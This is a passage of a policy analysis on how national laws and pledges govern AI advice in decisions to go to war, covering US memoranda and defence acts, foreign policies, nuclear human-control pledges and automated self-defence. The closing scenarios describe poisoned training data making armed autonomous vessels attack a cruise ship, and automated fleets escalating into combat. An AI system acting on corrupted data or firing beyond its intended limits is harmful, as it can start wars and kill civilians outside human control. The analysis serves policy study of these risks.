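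Observers disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, titled its piece *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Two former officials are more favourable in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft experiments on automation bias and once ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, finds more continuity than change, because both presidents made human commanders accountable for the use of AI. However, he doubts that people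 will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

Horowitz is right about the general principle, but his summary makes the accountability clause sound broader than it is. The clause makes commanders and agency heads answerable for "these obligations", and the obligations listed just before it concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. An agency head who sent the president a badly tested forecast of an attack would not obviously have breached any of them. For decisions on war, mostly broad language about the chain of command has carried over, and the specific rule on labelling is gone.

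Something like it could return, because the memorandum ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by early September. It asked for the policy to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules, in a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, require testing and human oversight for high-impact AI. The White House also ordered a classified annex, so some American safeguards may be secret.

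An older rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, also reduces the loss. It sets standards for American intelligence analysis and requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumption. An analyst who followed it properly would have to disclose a heavy reliance on a model, but the directive predates generative AI and does not state this requirement explicitly.

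### The Pentagon's principles and its 2026 strategy

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in both combat and office work: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability is the most useful principle for a decision on war because it calls for methods and data sources that people can audit, and for staff who understand the technology. An analyst could cite it when refusing to pass on a forecast that nobody could explain.

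The principles are department policy, so a secretary of defense can change them or set them aside. Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 did not repeal them, but it made them easier to override by creating a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the strategy as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also promoted AI agents for decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, which is the kind of software for which the principles matter most.

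### What Congress has enacted

The National Defense Authorization Act sets defence policy and authorises spending each year. The act for fiscal year 2026 (Public Law 119-60) has nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them intended to speed up adoption. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the main ones form a subtitle within a title on cyberspace. Congress has mostly regulated military AI as a kind of information technology, which may partly explain why the act covers models, networks and contractors but not the use of AI to advise leaders.

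Section 1533 comes closest to covering decision support. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team that will write a standard method for assessing AI models, including their performance, security and compliance with ethical principles. This gives the 2020 principles some basis in statute. The team must also create levels of assessment based on the risk of each use, and a process for approving uses. But Congress did not define "governance structures" or "use case-based risk", or set a minimum standard for models to meet.

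The deadlines are also late. The method is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, by which time developers will have replaced most of the models it uses today. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that this could exclude some of the most powerful systems, because few people may have access to them. The gap is especially serious for decisions on war. A tool that forecasts an adversary's next move for the joint chiefs and a few planners might have thirty users, so the act would not guarantee that it is assessed.

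Section 1535 requires a committee on the future of AI, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By 31 January 2027 it must send Congress a report that includes a strategy for guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making". No other AI provision in the act involves such senior officials. The committee could consider advice to the president, but it may not have time. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months, so it could meet just three or four times before the report is due. At the end of June 2026, nearly three months after the deadline for creating the committee, there was no public sign that it existed, though the act does not require the Pentagon to announce it.

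Two more provisions are law. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that must cover insider threats and data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data a model learns from. Data poisoning matters to war decisions because an enemy could use it to trigger a false alarm in a warning system or suppress a real one. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, but no such duty exists for decision-support systems.

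### The Senate's rules for 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved much stricter rules in its draft of the next defence act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the systems covered would have to let people supervise them, intervene and switch to manual control, and would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would require by law the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons, create a central record of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, which largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

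The draft would assign testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The legal requirement to test would be less effective if the office lacked the staff to carry it out.

In the debate over military AI, "use of force" usually means firing a weapon, not starting a war. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over the lethal use of force. A separate bill before the U.S. Congress, on human judgment in autonomous weapons, includes the application of force "against a target" in its definitions. The Senate draft would have "commanders and operators" exercise ultimate human responsibility. A president deciding whether to attack another country is not an operator. The president is commander-in-chief, but none of the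 draft's technical requirements would help with that decision.

Some less prominent sections might do more. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), as the Armed Services Committee sent it to the full chamber, includes a section headed "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs". If the section would make users trace a model's claims back to their sources, as its heading suggests, it could restore part of what the 2024 framework protected. The committee's summary also describes an assessment, led by a senior official, of whether reliance on AI is eroding essential military skills. This would produce evidence on one of the main worries about decision support, though only for fighting skills.

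The House took a lighter approach than the Senate committee, which wanted to write the standards itself. The House Armed Services Committee's published list of provisions includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The House version would have given the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, including procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force.

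Negotiators then combined the Senate committee's draft with the bill that the House had passed on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December. Its announcement does not list the AI rules they kept, so it is unconfirmed whether the Senate's requirements on human judgment survived. The text for the House, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes at least one modest AI provision, a pilot programme on tools for securing the data in AI systems. It also incorporates the annual intelligence authorisation, so Congress could in principle have used it to set one rule for both military planners and intelligence analysts.

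On 9 December the compromise was still a bill, so none of the Senate's rules was in force. The negotiated text sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). Legislators had spent months on human judgment over individual weapons, but they did not constrain the president's decisions about the war.

### Britain, Japan and Australia

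Britain's main document is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It turned the general ethical principles the ministry had published two years earlier into instructions. Its first part is a directive, so the armed forces and the ministry's civil servants must follow it. The publication covers AI throughout defence, including software for analysis and planning as well as weapons. Teams must assess and manage ethical risks for as long as a system is in use, and defence organisations must appoint senior officers for responsible AI.

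These duties for decision support are more complete than the Pentagon's current ones, but they apply only within the ministry. The directive covers Defence Intelligence, which is part of the ministry, but not the Joint Intelligence Committee, which is part of the Cabinet Office and sends its assessments to the prime minister. MI6 and GCHQ are also outside the ministry. An AI-assisted assessment could therefore begin under the directive and leave its scope before reaching the cabinet, and the directive contains nothing on how ministers should treat such an assessment.

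Japan's defence ministry published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. The uses the ministry wants to pursue include intelligence analysis and support for commanders' decisions. The policy warns of errors and bias, and requires human involvement because AI's role is to assist human judgment. But it contains few procedures, and the decision makers it covers are commanders. As in Britain, the prime minister and cabinet would not be subject to the rules, though the people advising them would be.

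Australia's most visible rules on AI do not cover the organisations that would advise on a war. The government's policy on the responsible use of AI, which took effect in September 2024, binds most federal agencies but exempts the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community. They may adopt parts of it voluntarily, and they may have internal rules of their own. The exemption is surprising because the defence department has funded much of the research on AI and the decision to go to war. In 2021 Australian defence scientists and their colleagues published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which includes practical tools such as a checklist and a risk matrix, but it is a research report, not government policy.

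### China, Russia, France and Israel

China is the only one of these states to have addressed starting a war in a public document on military AI. In a position paper for a UN weapons conference in December 2021, it argued that states should never use military AI as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony. It also warned that such systems could make strategic miscalculation worse. But the paper is a diplomatic statement to other governments and gives Chinese officials no duties. There is no public account of what the Communist Party's leaders or the Central Military Commission must do before they rely on a machine's assessment. The statement about starting wars condemns using AI for that purpose, so it would not help a leader who sincerely believed a false warning.

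In 2023, Russia told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons that its defence ministry had adopted a concept in 2022 that, as its title suggests, covers the development and use of AI in weapons. Russia has not made public how AI is used to inform the president and the Security Council, the body of senior officials that advises him.

France has written more about military AI. Its defence ministry's 2019 AI strategy listed support for planning and decisions as a priority, and in 2020 the ministry set up a standing ethics committee. The committee's 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons rejected fully autonomous ones, but it was only advice to the minister, and it concerned weapons rather than the decision to go to war. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding on France, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

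Israel has probably had more experience with AI in war than any of these states except the United States, but it has published no comparable military directive. Its 2023 policy on AI regulation was for civilian industry. In June 2024 the Israeli military publicly defended its data systems as tools that help analysts and do not replace them. That statement described the military's targeting practice but gave outsiders no rule to check the practice against.

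All four governments may have classified instructions, but a secret safeguard offers little reassurance to anyone trying to judge whether they would use AI with restraint. Another state in a crisis has to plan without knowing about the safeguard.

### Why the rules stop short of the cabinet

The complaint about the political level is largely correct, as a comparison of the main documents shows.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Does it bind? | Does it cover decision support? | Does it reach ministers or heads of government? |
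|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum and framework, 2024 | Rescinded in June 2026 | Bound agencies | Yes | Only through what they read |
| US memorandum, 2026 | In force | Binds agencies | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Pentagon principles, 2020 | Not repealed, but weaker | Department policy, open to waiver | Yes | No |
| US defence act for 2026 | Law | Binds the Pentagon | Yes, but assessments are guaranteed only for widely used systems | Involves the deputy secretary of defense, not the president |
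| Senate AI rules for 2027 | Proposed | Would bind the Pentagon | Partly | No |
| British directive, 2024 | In force | Binds the defence ministry | Yes | No |
| Japanese basic policy, 2024 | In force as policy | Guides the defence ministry | Yes, for commanders | No |
| Australian government policy, 2024 | In force, with defence and intelligence exempt | Not on those agencies | Not in those agencies | Not on defence or intelligence |
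| Chinese position paper, 2021 | Diplomatic statement | No | Military AI in general | Mentions starting a war, but sets no procedure |

Most of the general policies cover decision support as well as weapons, if only because they cover all AI. But they contain nothing about how the people who decide on war use AI advice.

National rules on military AI may omit leaders more because of how governments divide authority than because nobody considered them. A defence ministry writes rules for its own staff and has no authority over a prime minister. A president can instruct agencies by memorandum, but can also depart from the memorandum or revoke it, as happened in June. Only a constitution, a statute or a court could bind the head of government, and legislatures have so far used their AI statutes to instruct defence departments.

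A rule can protect the decision to go to war without applying to the leader, because leaders seldom handle raw AI output. If analysts must test a model, state its error rate and label what it produced, the president gets better advice even if the rule places no duties on the president. The American framework of 2024 worked this way, and it is the main exception to the complaint that national rules on military AI do not reach the decision to go to war. A government that wanted to fill the gap could start by extending such rules to the offices that prepare cabinet papers and presidential briefings.

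A labelling rule would still leave a leader free to ignore the label, skip the briefing or try different models until one gave a welcome answer. How easily the rule could be removed would depend on who made it. A president ended the 2024 labelling duty with a signature, whereas repealing section 1533 would take an act of Congress. Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress involved in governing national security AI, and Nguyen would have it write the main parts of the 2026 memorandum into law. But that memorandum no longer requires anyone to tell the president which parts of a briefing came from AI, so codifying it would not restore that duty for decisions on war.

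## Which decisions have states reserved for people?

Whether to use nuclear weapons is the only decision about force that several governments have jointly and publicly reserved for people. No comparable promise covers the decision to start a conventional war. Some of the nuclear promises cover only the decision itself, while others also cover the work that informs it.

### The pledges and their wording

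In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a working paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, made much the same commitment about the president's decisions. Erskine and Miller note that the Pentagon repeated it in its 2024 update to nuclear planning guidance.

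Read literally, the word "informing" means that a person must take part in warning and analysis as well as the launch. But the three governments have not published a list of the actions they consider critical, or said what the person must do. The Posture Review also included plans for "advanced" decision support for nuclear command, which Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, takes to include AI. The American pledge therefore does not seem intended to keep AI out of what a president reads.

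Neither document is legally binding. The working paper is a political statement, and a posture review is one administration's policy, which the next administration can replace. The Biden administration's 2024 framework did turn the pledge into an instruction to agencies, but President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 appears to have withdrawn it.

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first such commitment alongside the United States. It is narrower than the 2022 wording, because a government could let AI detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, and still comply as long as a person gave the order. The understanding is not part of a treaty and has no means of verification.

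AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the two presidents agreed to this easily because neither would ever have let AI decide. That is probably true of these two governments, but automating the decision has had supporters. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to automate retaliation. By most accounts, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system in the 1980s before settling on Perimeter, which leaves the last step to officers in a bunker.

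American law contains a weaker version of the rule. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 states that, as a matter of policy, AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The provision is in force, and a president cannot repeal it alone, but it sets no procedure or penalty. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a stricter law that, according to Guerra (2025), would require human oversight of every process that informs or executes a nuclear launch. It was still a bill when Guerra wrote. Guerra recommends legislation partly to build confidence with China, which makes sense because Beijing has more reason to trust a promise that one president can't cancel. The Senate committee's draft defence act for 2027 would also ban using AI to decide on a launch, but the ban may or may not have survived negotiations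 with the House.

### Russia, China and the votes at the United Nations

Russia did not join any of these pledges. TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* reported that the United States had asked Moscow and Beijing for an assurance. Russia's published nuclear doctrine gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but it contains no promise about AI. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. A Russian president could personally order its use and then have little control over it.

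In 2025, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intended to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use (*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*).

Other countries have tried to turn these statements into a general rule. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and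 North Korea voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

France, Britain and the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution that included a principle of human control they had proclaimed three years earlier. They could have objected to it without wanting a machine to decide, because it also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use and asks governments to report on arrangements they normally keep secret. The vote did not cancel their earlier pledges, but it suggests that they want to define human control for themselves. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind them.

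The latest appeal came on 4 December 2026, from the first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The 75 countries that have ratified the treaty called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report.

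### From warning to launch

Under American procedure for a missile attack, crews assess the warning and the president is briefed before deciding how to respond. A missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that or less. In widely used estimates, Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, gave warning crews about three minutes for a first assessment and said the president's briefing on the options could be as short as 30 seconds. After the decision, land-based missiles would leave their silos in about five minutes and submarines would fire in about fifteen. Estimates of the president's time to decide range from about six minutes, the figure Ronald Reagan gave in his memoirs, to about twelve.

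| Step | Approximate time | What AI could do | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of rising missiles | 1 minute | Separate missiles from fires, sunlight and space launches | No one at this point |
| Crews assess the warning | 3 minutes | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into a level of confidence | Warning crews |
| Officers brief the president | 30 seconds or more | Draft the summary, forecast the adversary's next move, estimate casualties | Senior officers |
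| The president decides | 6 to 12 minutes | Rank the options and answer questions | The president |
| Commanders send the order and crews launch | 5 minutes from land, 15 from submarines | Match weapons to targets and route messages | Crews, who check that the order is authentic |

The third column lists possible uses because the real ones are mostly secret. Some evidence about the earlier steps is public. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. In March 2026 the commander called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission and said they help it interpret vast streams of data.

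The Lima understanding covers only the fourth row of the table. The 2022 wording could also cover the other rows if governments count those steps as critical. Even then, each person mostly approves what the previous step produced. Without giving an order, software may have filtered the signals, set the level of confidence and shortened the list of options by the time the president chooses.

The United States has long sought to confirm missile warnings with two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect heat and radars that track the missiles themselves, because a single fault is unlikely to cause a false warning from both. No pledge forbids using a model to combine their readings into one score, but doing so could easily undo this older safeguard. The crew might see a high-confidence warning and not notice that only one sensor supported it.

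Faster software could also give the president more time to think, two minutes more if it cut the assessment from three minutes to one. Kimball worries that commanders will instead use the speed to raise the tempo of operations, leaving people less room to oversee both the key decisions and the plans behind them. Horowitz (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that the risks of AI could make decision makers more cautious about where they use algorithms, including in early warning. No real crisis has tested either prediction. Strategic Command may be cautious in other ways, but its remarks show that it is not keeping AI away from its data.

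Only a leader who wants to launch before incoming missiles land has to decide within minutes. A president can also wait, since submarines at sea would survive an attack and could retaliate later. A leader who is considering using nuclear weapons first faces no incoming missiles and may have hours or days, which is enough time for checks that would be impossible in a twelve-minute emergency.

### When agencies bring different answers

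Erskine and Miller doubt that a large government would have one AI system with one person at the end of it, as the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The eighteen American intelligence organisations guard their independence and often cooperate badly, so they may well build or adapt their own AI systems. A president could then receive several contradictory AI assessments of the same event.

Suppose one agency's model uses satellite images to estimate a 70 per cent chance that an adversary is preparing to launch, while another agency's model uses intercepted messages and estimates 20 per cent. An official who averages the two will tell the president 45 per cent, which hides the disagreement. It would be more useful to know why the estimates differ. Perhaps the images show a routine exercise and the messages confirm it, or perhaps the adversary has stopped sending messages because an attack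 is close. Ten minutes would hardly be enough for analysts to investigate this, though a week would be.

Open disagreement between agencies' AI models is probably safer than having every agency consult the same model, because a leader may mistake one model's repeated answer for independent agreement. Disagreement at least shows the leader that the evidence is uncertain. But it also lets a leader who has already decided cite whichever model supports the decision. None of the nuclear pledges addresses how governments should reconcile competing assessments.

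### Is the human in the loop a formality?

Erskine and Miller fear that leaders may be "merely endorsing computer-generated outputs" they cannot understand or check. The experiments on automation bias give this some support, since people deferred most to automated systems when they had little other information, as a president facing a missile warning would.

The usual counterexample is the false alarm of 1983, when Stanislav Petrov rejected the machine's warning. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the system reported five missiles at its highest level of confidence, and that procedure required Petrov to pass the alarm on at once. They think a Soviet strike would have been almost certain if he had. That overstates the danger, because his superiors could also have doubted the alarm, and Soviet radars would not have confirmed it. Petrov was several steps below anyone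 who could order a launch, so a state that promised to reserve only the final decision for people could replace him with software and still keep its promise.

The argument that human approval is a formality is strongest against the narrow version of the pledge, but the pledge still has value. A person might refuse to fire on a false alarm that would trigger a fully automatic system, and even a small chance of refusal is worth having when the alternative is nuclear war.

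A stricter definition of human control would deal with part of the problem, though it wouldn't give anyone more time to decide. Governments could specify which posts a person must fill, what evidence that person must see besides the model's output, and who has the authority to reject a warning. Resolution 80/23 asks states to put human control into operation as well as affirm it, but it doesn't specify how.

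To gain more time, states would have to change how they deploy their weapons. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, while France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. If Russia and the United States took their land-based missiles off high alert, a false warning would matter less, whether it came from a model, a faulty chip or a tired officer. Critics usually object that missiles in silos would become easier to destroy, and that a rush to put them back on alert could make a crisis worse. The trend may also be toward higher alert, since the Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building the means to launch on warning.

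The third remedy is to require a second person's approval. In France, Russia and the United States the leader can order a nuclear strike alone, while China may require a collective decision. American launch crews work in pairs, but they check only that an order is genuine and don't judge whether it is wise. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the secretary of defense and the attorney general should have to certify any order for the first use of nuclear weapons, but Congress has not enacted such a rule. SIPRI suggests several layers of human authorisation at critical points, and Johnson recommends multiple human confirmations before any high-stakes military action.

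Johnson supports this with an invented crisis in 2030. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an autonomous Chinese vessel, each side's AI interprets the other's precautions as aggression, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. People are present throughout but cannot keep up with the AIs' recommendations. The scenario is not evidence of how likely such a war is, but it supports the remedy better than a missile warning would, because 48 hours is plenty of time to ask a second person.

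Two people who read the same briefing may make the same mistake. A second approver is most useful when they have other sources, such as a radar report that has not been merged with other data or a direct line to the adversary's government. SIPRI makes the related recommendation that training prepare operators to cross-check information from several systems and to challenge what an AI recommends.

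### Limiting what an AI warning may trigger

In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy briefs compiled by Erskine, Benjamin Zala of Monash University proposes allowing AI in early warning but limiting what governments use its warnings for. He would give priority to tasks such as calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack and spotting anomalies that help to verify arms control agreements.

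A state might move its mobile missile launchers out of their bases on a warning from an AI system, but not treat that warning as enough to support a recommendation to fire. The launchers would survive the attack if the warning was true, which would give the leader less reason to hurry, and they could drive back if it was false. Zala also thinks AI could reassure a state that its forces would survive a first strike, which would reduce the pressure to use them early.

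The proposal addresses the danger better than a rule about who gives the order, because it restricts the machine's influence before the president is involved. But it would be hard to enforce. Officers who have seen an alarming forecast can't forget it when they consider retaliation, and a president who hears that the launchers are moving will ask why. Evasive action can also look like preparation for an attack, so a state that adopted the rule would have to explain it to its adversaries beforehand. Zala recommends regular talks on shared dangers and red lines.

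Zala would also extend risk assessments to allies without nuclear weapons. This matters to Australia because the joint base at Pine Gap relays data from American early-warning satellites. An Australian rule on AI in early-warning systems could affect an American nuclear decision. No nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted Zala's proposed limits.

### Nuclear risks from conventional AI

Even if a leader keeps full control of nuclear weapons, AI elsewhere in the armed forces could increase the pressure to use them. This is the main concern of SIPRI's analysis of AI outside nuclear systems. States often use the same equipment for nuclear and conventional purposes. American early-warning satellites, for instance, detect both kinds of attack, so an AI-assisted cyberattack on one during a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear war.

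AI can also make it easier to find and destroy the weapons a state relies on for retaliation, such as mobile missiles and submarines. A government that expects to lose them may decide to use them first. SIPRI thinks large, varied arsenals will probably remain secure in the near term, but that smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, are more exposed. Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use.

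In these cases the machine's information may be accurate and the leader may understand it well. Better definitions of human control would not help much, because the danger comes from what the conventional weapons can do. SIPRI suggests hotlines and advance notification to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. The nuclear pledges still allow states to develop the conventional systems, including ones that respond to an attack without waiting for a person.

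## Can a state automate its defence without letting a machine start a war?

Some conventional defences can already fire without waiting for a person, usually because a person would be too slow. A ship's radar may not detect a missile flying just above the waves until it is about 25 kilometres away. A missile travelling at one kilometre per second would then arrive in 25 seconds, so the crew has to switch on an automatic mode beforehand. Malicious code can cross a network in less time than it takes to telephone a minister. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so operators may have no way to give a submerged uncrewed vehicle permission to fire.

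In all these cases officials decide in advance what a system will do later, and the danger depends heavily on what they allow it to hit. An interceptor destroys an incoming missile without attacking the other state's forces, but a system that fires back at the ship that launched the missile may start a war. Interception can still kill the wrong people, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed, but it commits the government to much less. Older automatic defences mostly only intercepted incoming weapons. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American policy group, warns that armed forces are now using modern AI in a much wider range of operations.

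### Who may delegate the start of hostilities?

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, asks whether a state that automates its self-defence has delegated the decision to go to war, and whether its own law allows that. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she compares automation with the authority presidents have given officers. Eisenhower authorised seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the armed forces carry out offensive cyber operations without asking first. A machine could receive similar authority. A cyber defence might respond to an attack on a military base by setting off code hidden in the attacker's systems, causing physical damage.

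In the United States, the chain of delegation starts with Congress. According to *Delegating War Powers* (2024), every major American war of the previous sixty years rested on authority that Congress had given the president. Presidents also claim a constitutional power to repel sudden attacks without asking Congress, and an automated defence would most likely rely on that power. German law requires the Bundestag to approve armed deployments, but approval can come afterwards when the danger is urgent, an exception that would probably cover most automatic responses.

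Delegating authority to subordinates has drawbacks even when only people are involved. According to *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, the public finds it harder to hold anyone accountable, the person acting may not do what the president intended, and junior officials tend to pay less attention to the wider diplomatic situation. Delegating to a machine makes the last two problems worse. An officer who knows that peace talks opened this morning may hesitate to fire, but an automated system will take account of the talks only if someone has included them in its inputs.

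A government lawyer could reply that nobody has delegated the decision, because the president made it when approving the system's rules and the machine merely carries it out. A critic might answer that this argument works for some rules and not others, depending on how much the rule leaves open.

An order to shoot down any missile that comes within ten kilometres of a ship leaves the machine very little to decide. But if the order is to respond when the country is "under attack", the software must decide whether there is an attack, which is the main thing a president is supposed to judge.

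In her brief for the policy report compiled by Erskine, Deeks urges Australia's defence department to seek clear instructions from senior leaders on whether domestic law allows them to delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and under what standards. To be useful, the instructions would have to state where and when the system may act, what it may hit, what counts as an attack, how much force it may use and when it must stop. In a March 2026 lecture reported by Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks also suggested that Congress require the president to approve high-risk uses of national security AI, with the law on covert action as one model, but both ideas are still proposals.

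### The flawed fleet

Deeks describes three scenarios in which automated self-defence goes wrong, all involving armed underwater vehicles. In the first, State A builds a fleet that stays at sea indefinitely and fires missiles at the source of any attack that has begun or seems imminent. The fleet passes the navy's usual tests, both during development and in realistic conditions. Two warships from State B then sail through A's territorial waters, which the law of the sea allows if they pass peacefully. The software wrongly classifies them as about to attack, and the vehicles sink both.

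The cause might be poor training data, weak tests, an over-sensitive threshold or waters for which the system was unsuited. A's engineers may never find out which. But A could have interrupted the sequence without knowing the cause:

- **Place and time.** A could have kept the fleet away from routes that foreign warships use, or activated it only for the days of a particular crisis.
- **Target.** A could have allowed the vehicles to fire only at weapons already in flight or in the water. With no missile or torpedo coming, they would have had nothing to shoot at.
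- **Return to human control.** If each vehicle had to stop and report after its first shot, and the others had to stop with it, the second warship might have survived.

The target limit is the most valuable of these because it removes the need for prediction, but it also means A gives up the chance to hit an attacker before the attacker fires.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Army Ranger's argument for human judgment, accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as the open ocean, though not in close ground combat. That is a sensible reason to limit automation by place. It helps less here, because the vehicles identified the warships correctly but misjudged their intentions, which are not much easier to judge on an empty sea.

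Better testing would also help, but rare errors are hard to rule out. Suppose the fleet assesses 20,000 passing vessels a year and mistakes one in 100,000 for an attacker. It will attack an innocent ship about once every five years. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than one in 100,000, testers would need roughly 300,000 realistic trials without a mistake, and they might have to start again after each major software update. Deeks recommends that states hesitate to deploy such systems unless they are more accurate than people, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily. Even that standard may be too low, because a fleet that assesses far more ships than any crew could may still make more mistakes in total.

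### The poisoned fleet

In the second scenario, State B corrupts the data that State A uses to train its vehicles. The vehicles later classify a cruise ship from State C, with 1,000 passengers, as a warship about to attack, and fire at it and at a naval operations centre on C's territory. C now has a reason to strike back at A, although B caused the error.

Protecting the data is the obvious safeguard, and Deeks would also have friendly hackers try to break into the system before an enemy does. Good tests might reveal the damage if B poisoned the data early, but they would miss any change B made to the software after A had finished testing. To guard against that, A would need a way to detect the change and disable the fleet.

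Some limits would work even if A never noticed the intrusion, provided they are outside the model that B corrupted. A separate mechanism could block any missile aimed at land, which would have spared the operations centre. Another could check each target against a register of passenger ships, although an enemy warship might imitate a civilian one. A would still have to contact C at once and show it what went wrong, perhaps by opening the vehicles' technical records to C's investigators, which few navies would want to do.

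### Two fleets that escalate

In the third scenario, both fleets function properly and no one tampers with anything. A's vehicles detect B's just outside A's territorial waters and move closer, using active sonar to identify them. B's vehicles respond by jamming the sonar. A's vehicles are programmed to treat jamming as hostile, so they fire warning shots. B's vehicles are programmed to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they sink all of A's.

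Each rule looks defensible alone, but together they lead to a fight. Limits on the response could have stopped the sequence at several points. A could have removed jamming from its triggers, since jamming sinks nothing, or required other warnings before any shot. B could have programmed its vehicles to retreat, since they had no crew to protect and losing a few machines is far less harmful than a war.

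The two states could also have discovered the problem by testing, but neither had expected its vehicles to meet another uncrewed fleet. Deeks proposes that the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) test their AI systems against one another in both cooperative and hostile roles, as the Five AIs Act, a bill in the US Congress, has suggested. This would show how allied systems interact. But an adversary's software is secret, so testers would have to imitate it using intelligence and guesswork, and their imitation could omit the rule that causes the problem.

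People can set off the same sequence. Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, discusses a hypothetical from a New York Times blog in which Estonian and Russian patrols, each with an armed robot, meet at the border. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle, and the Russian robot responds automatically, whereas a human sentry might have seen him fall.

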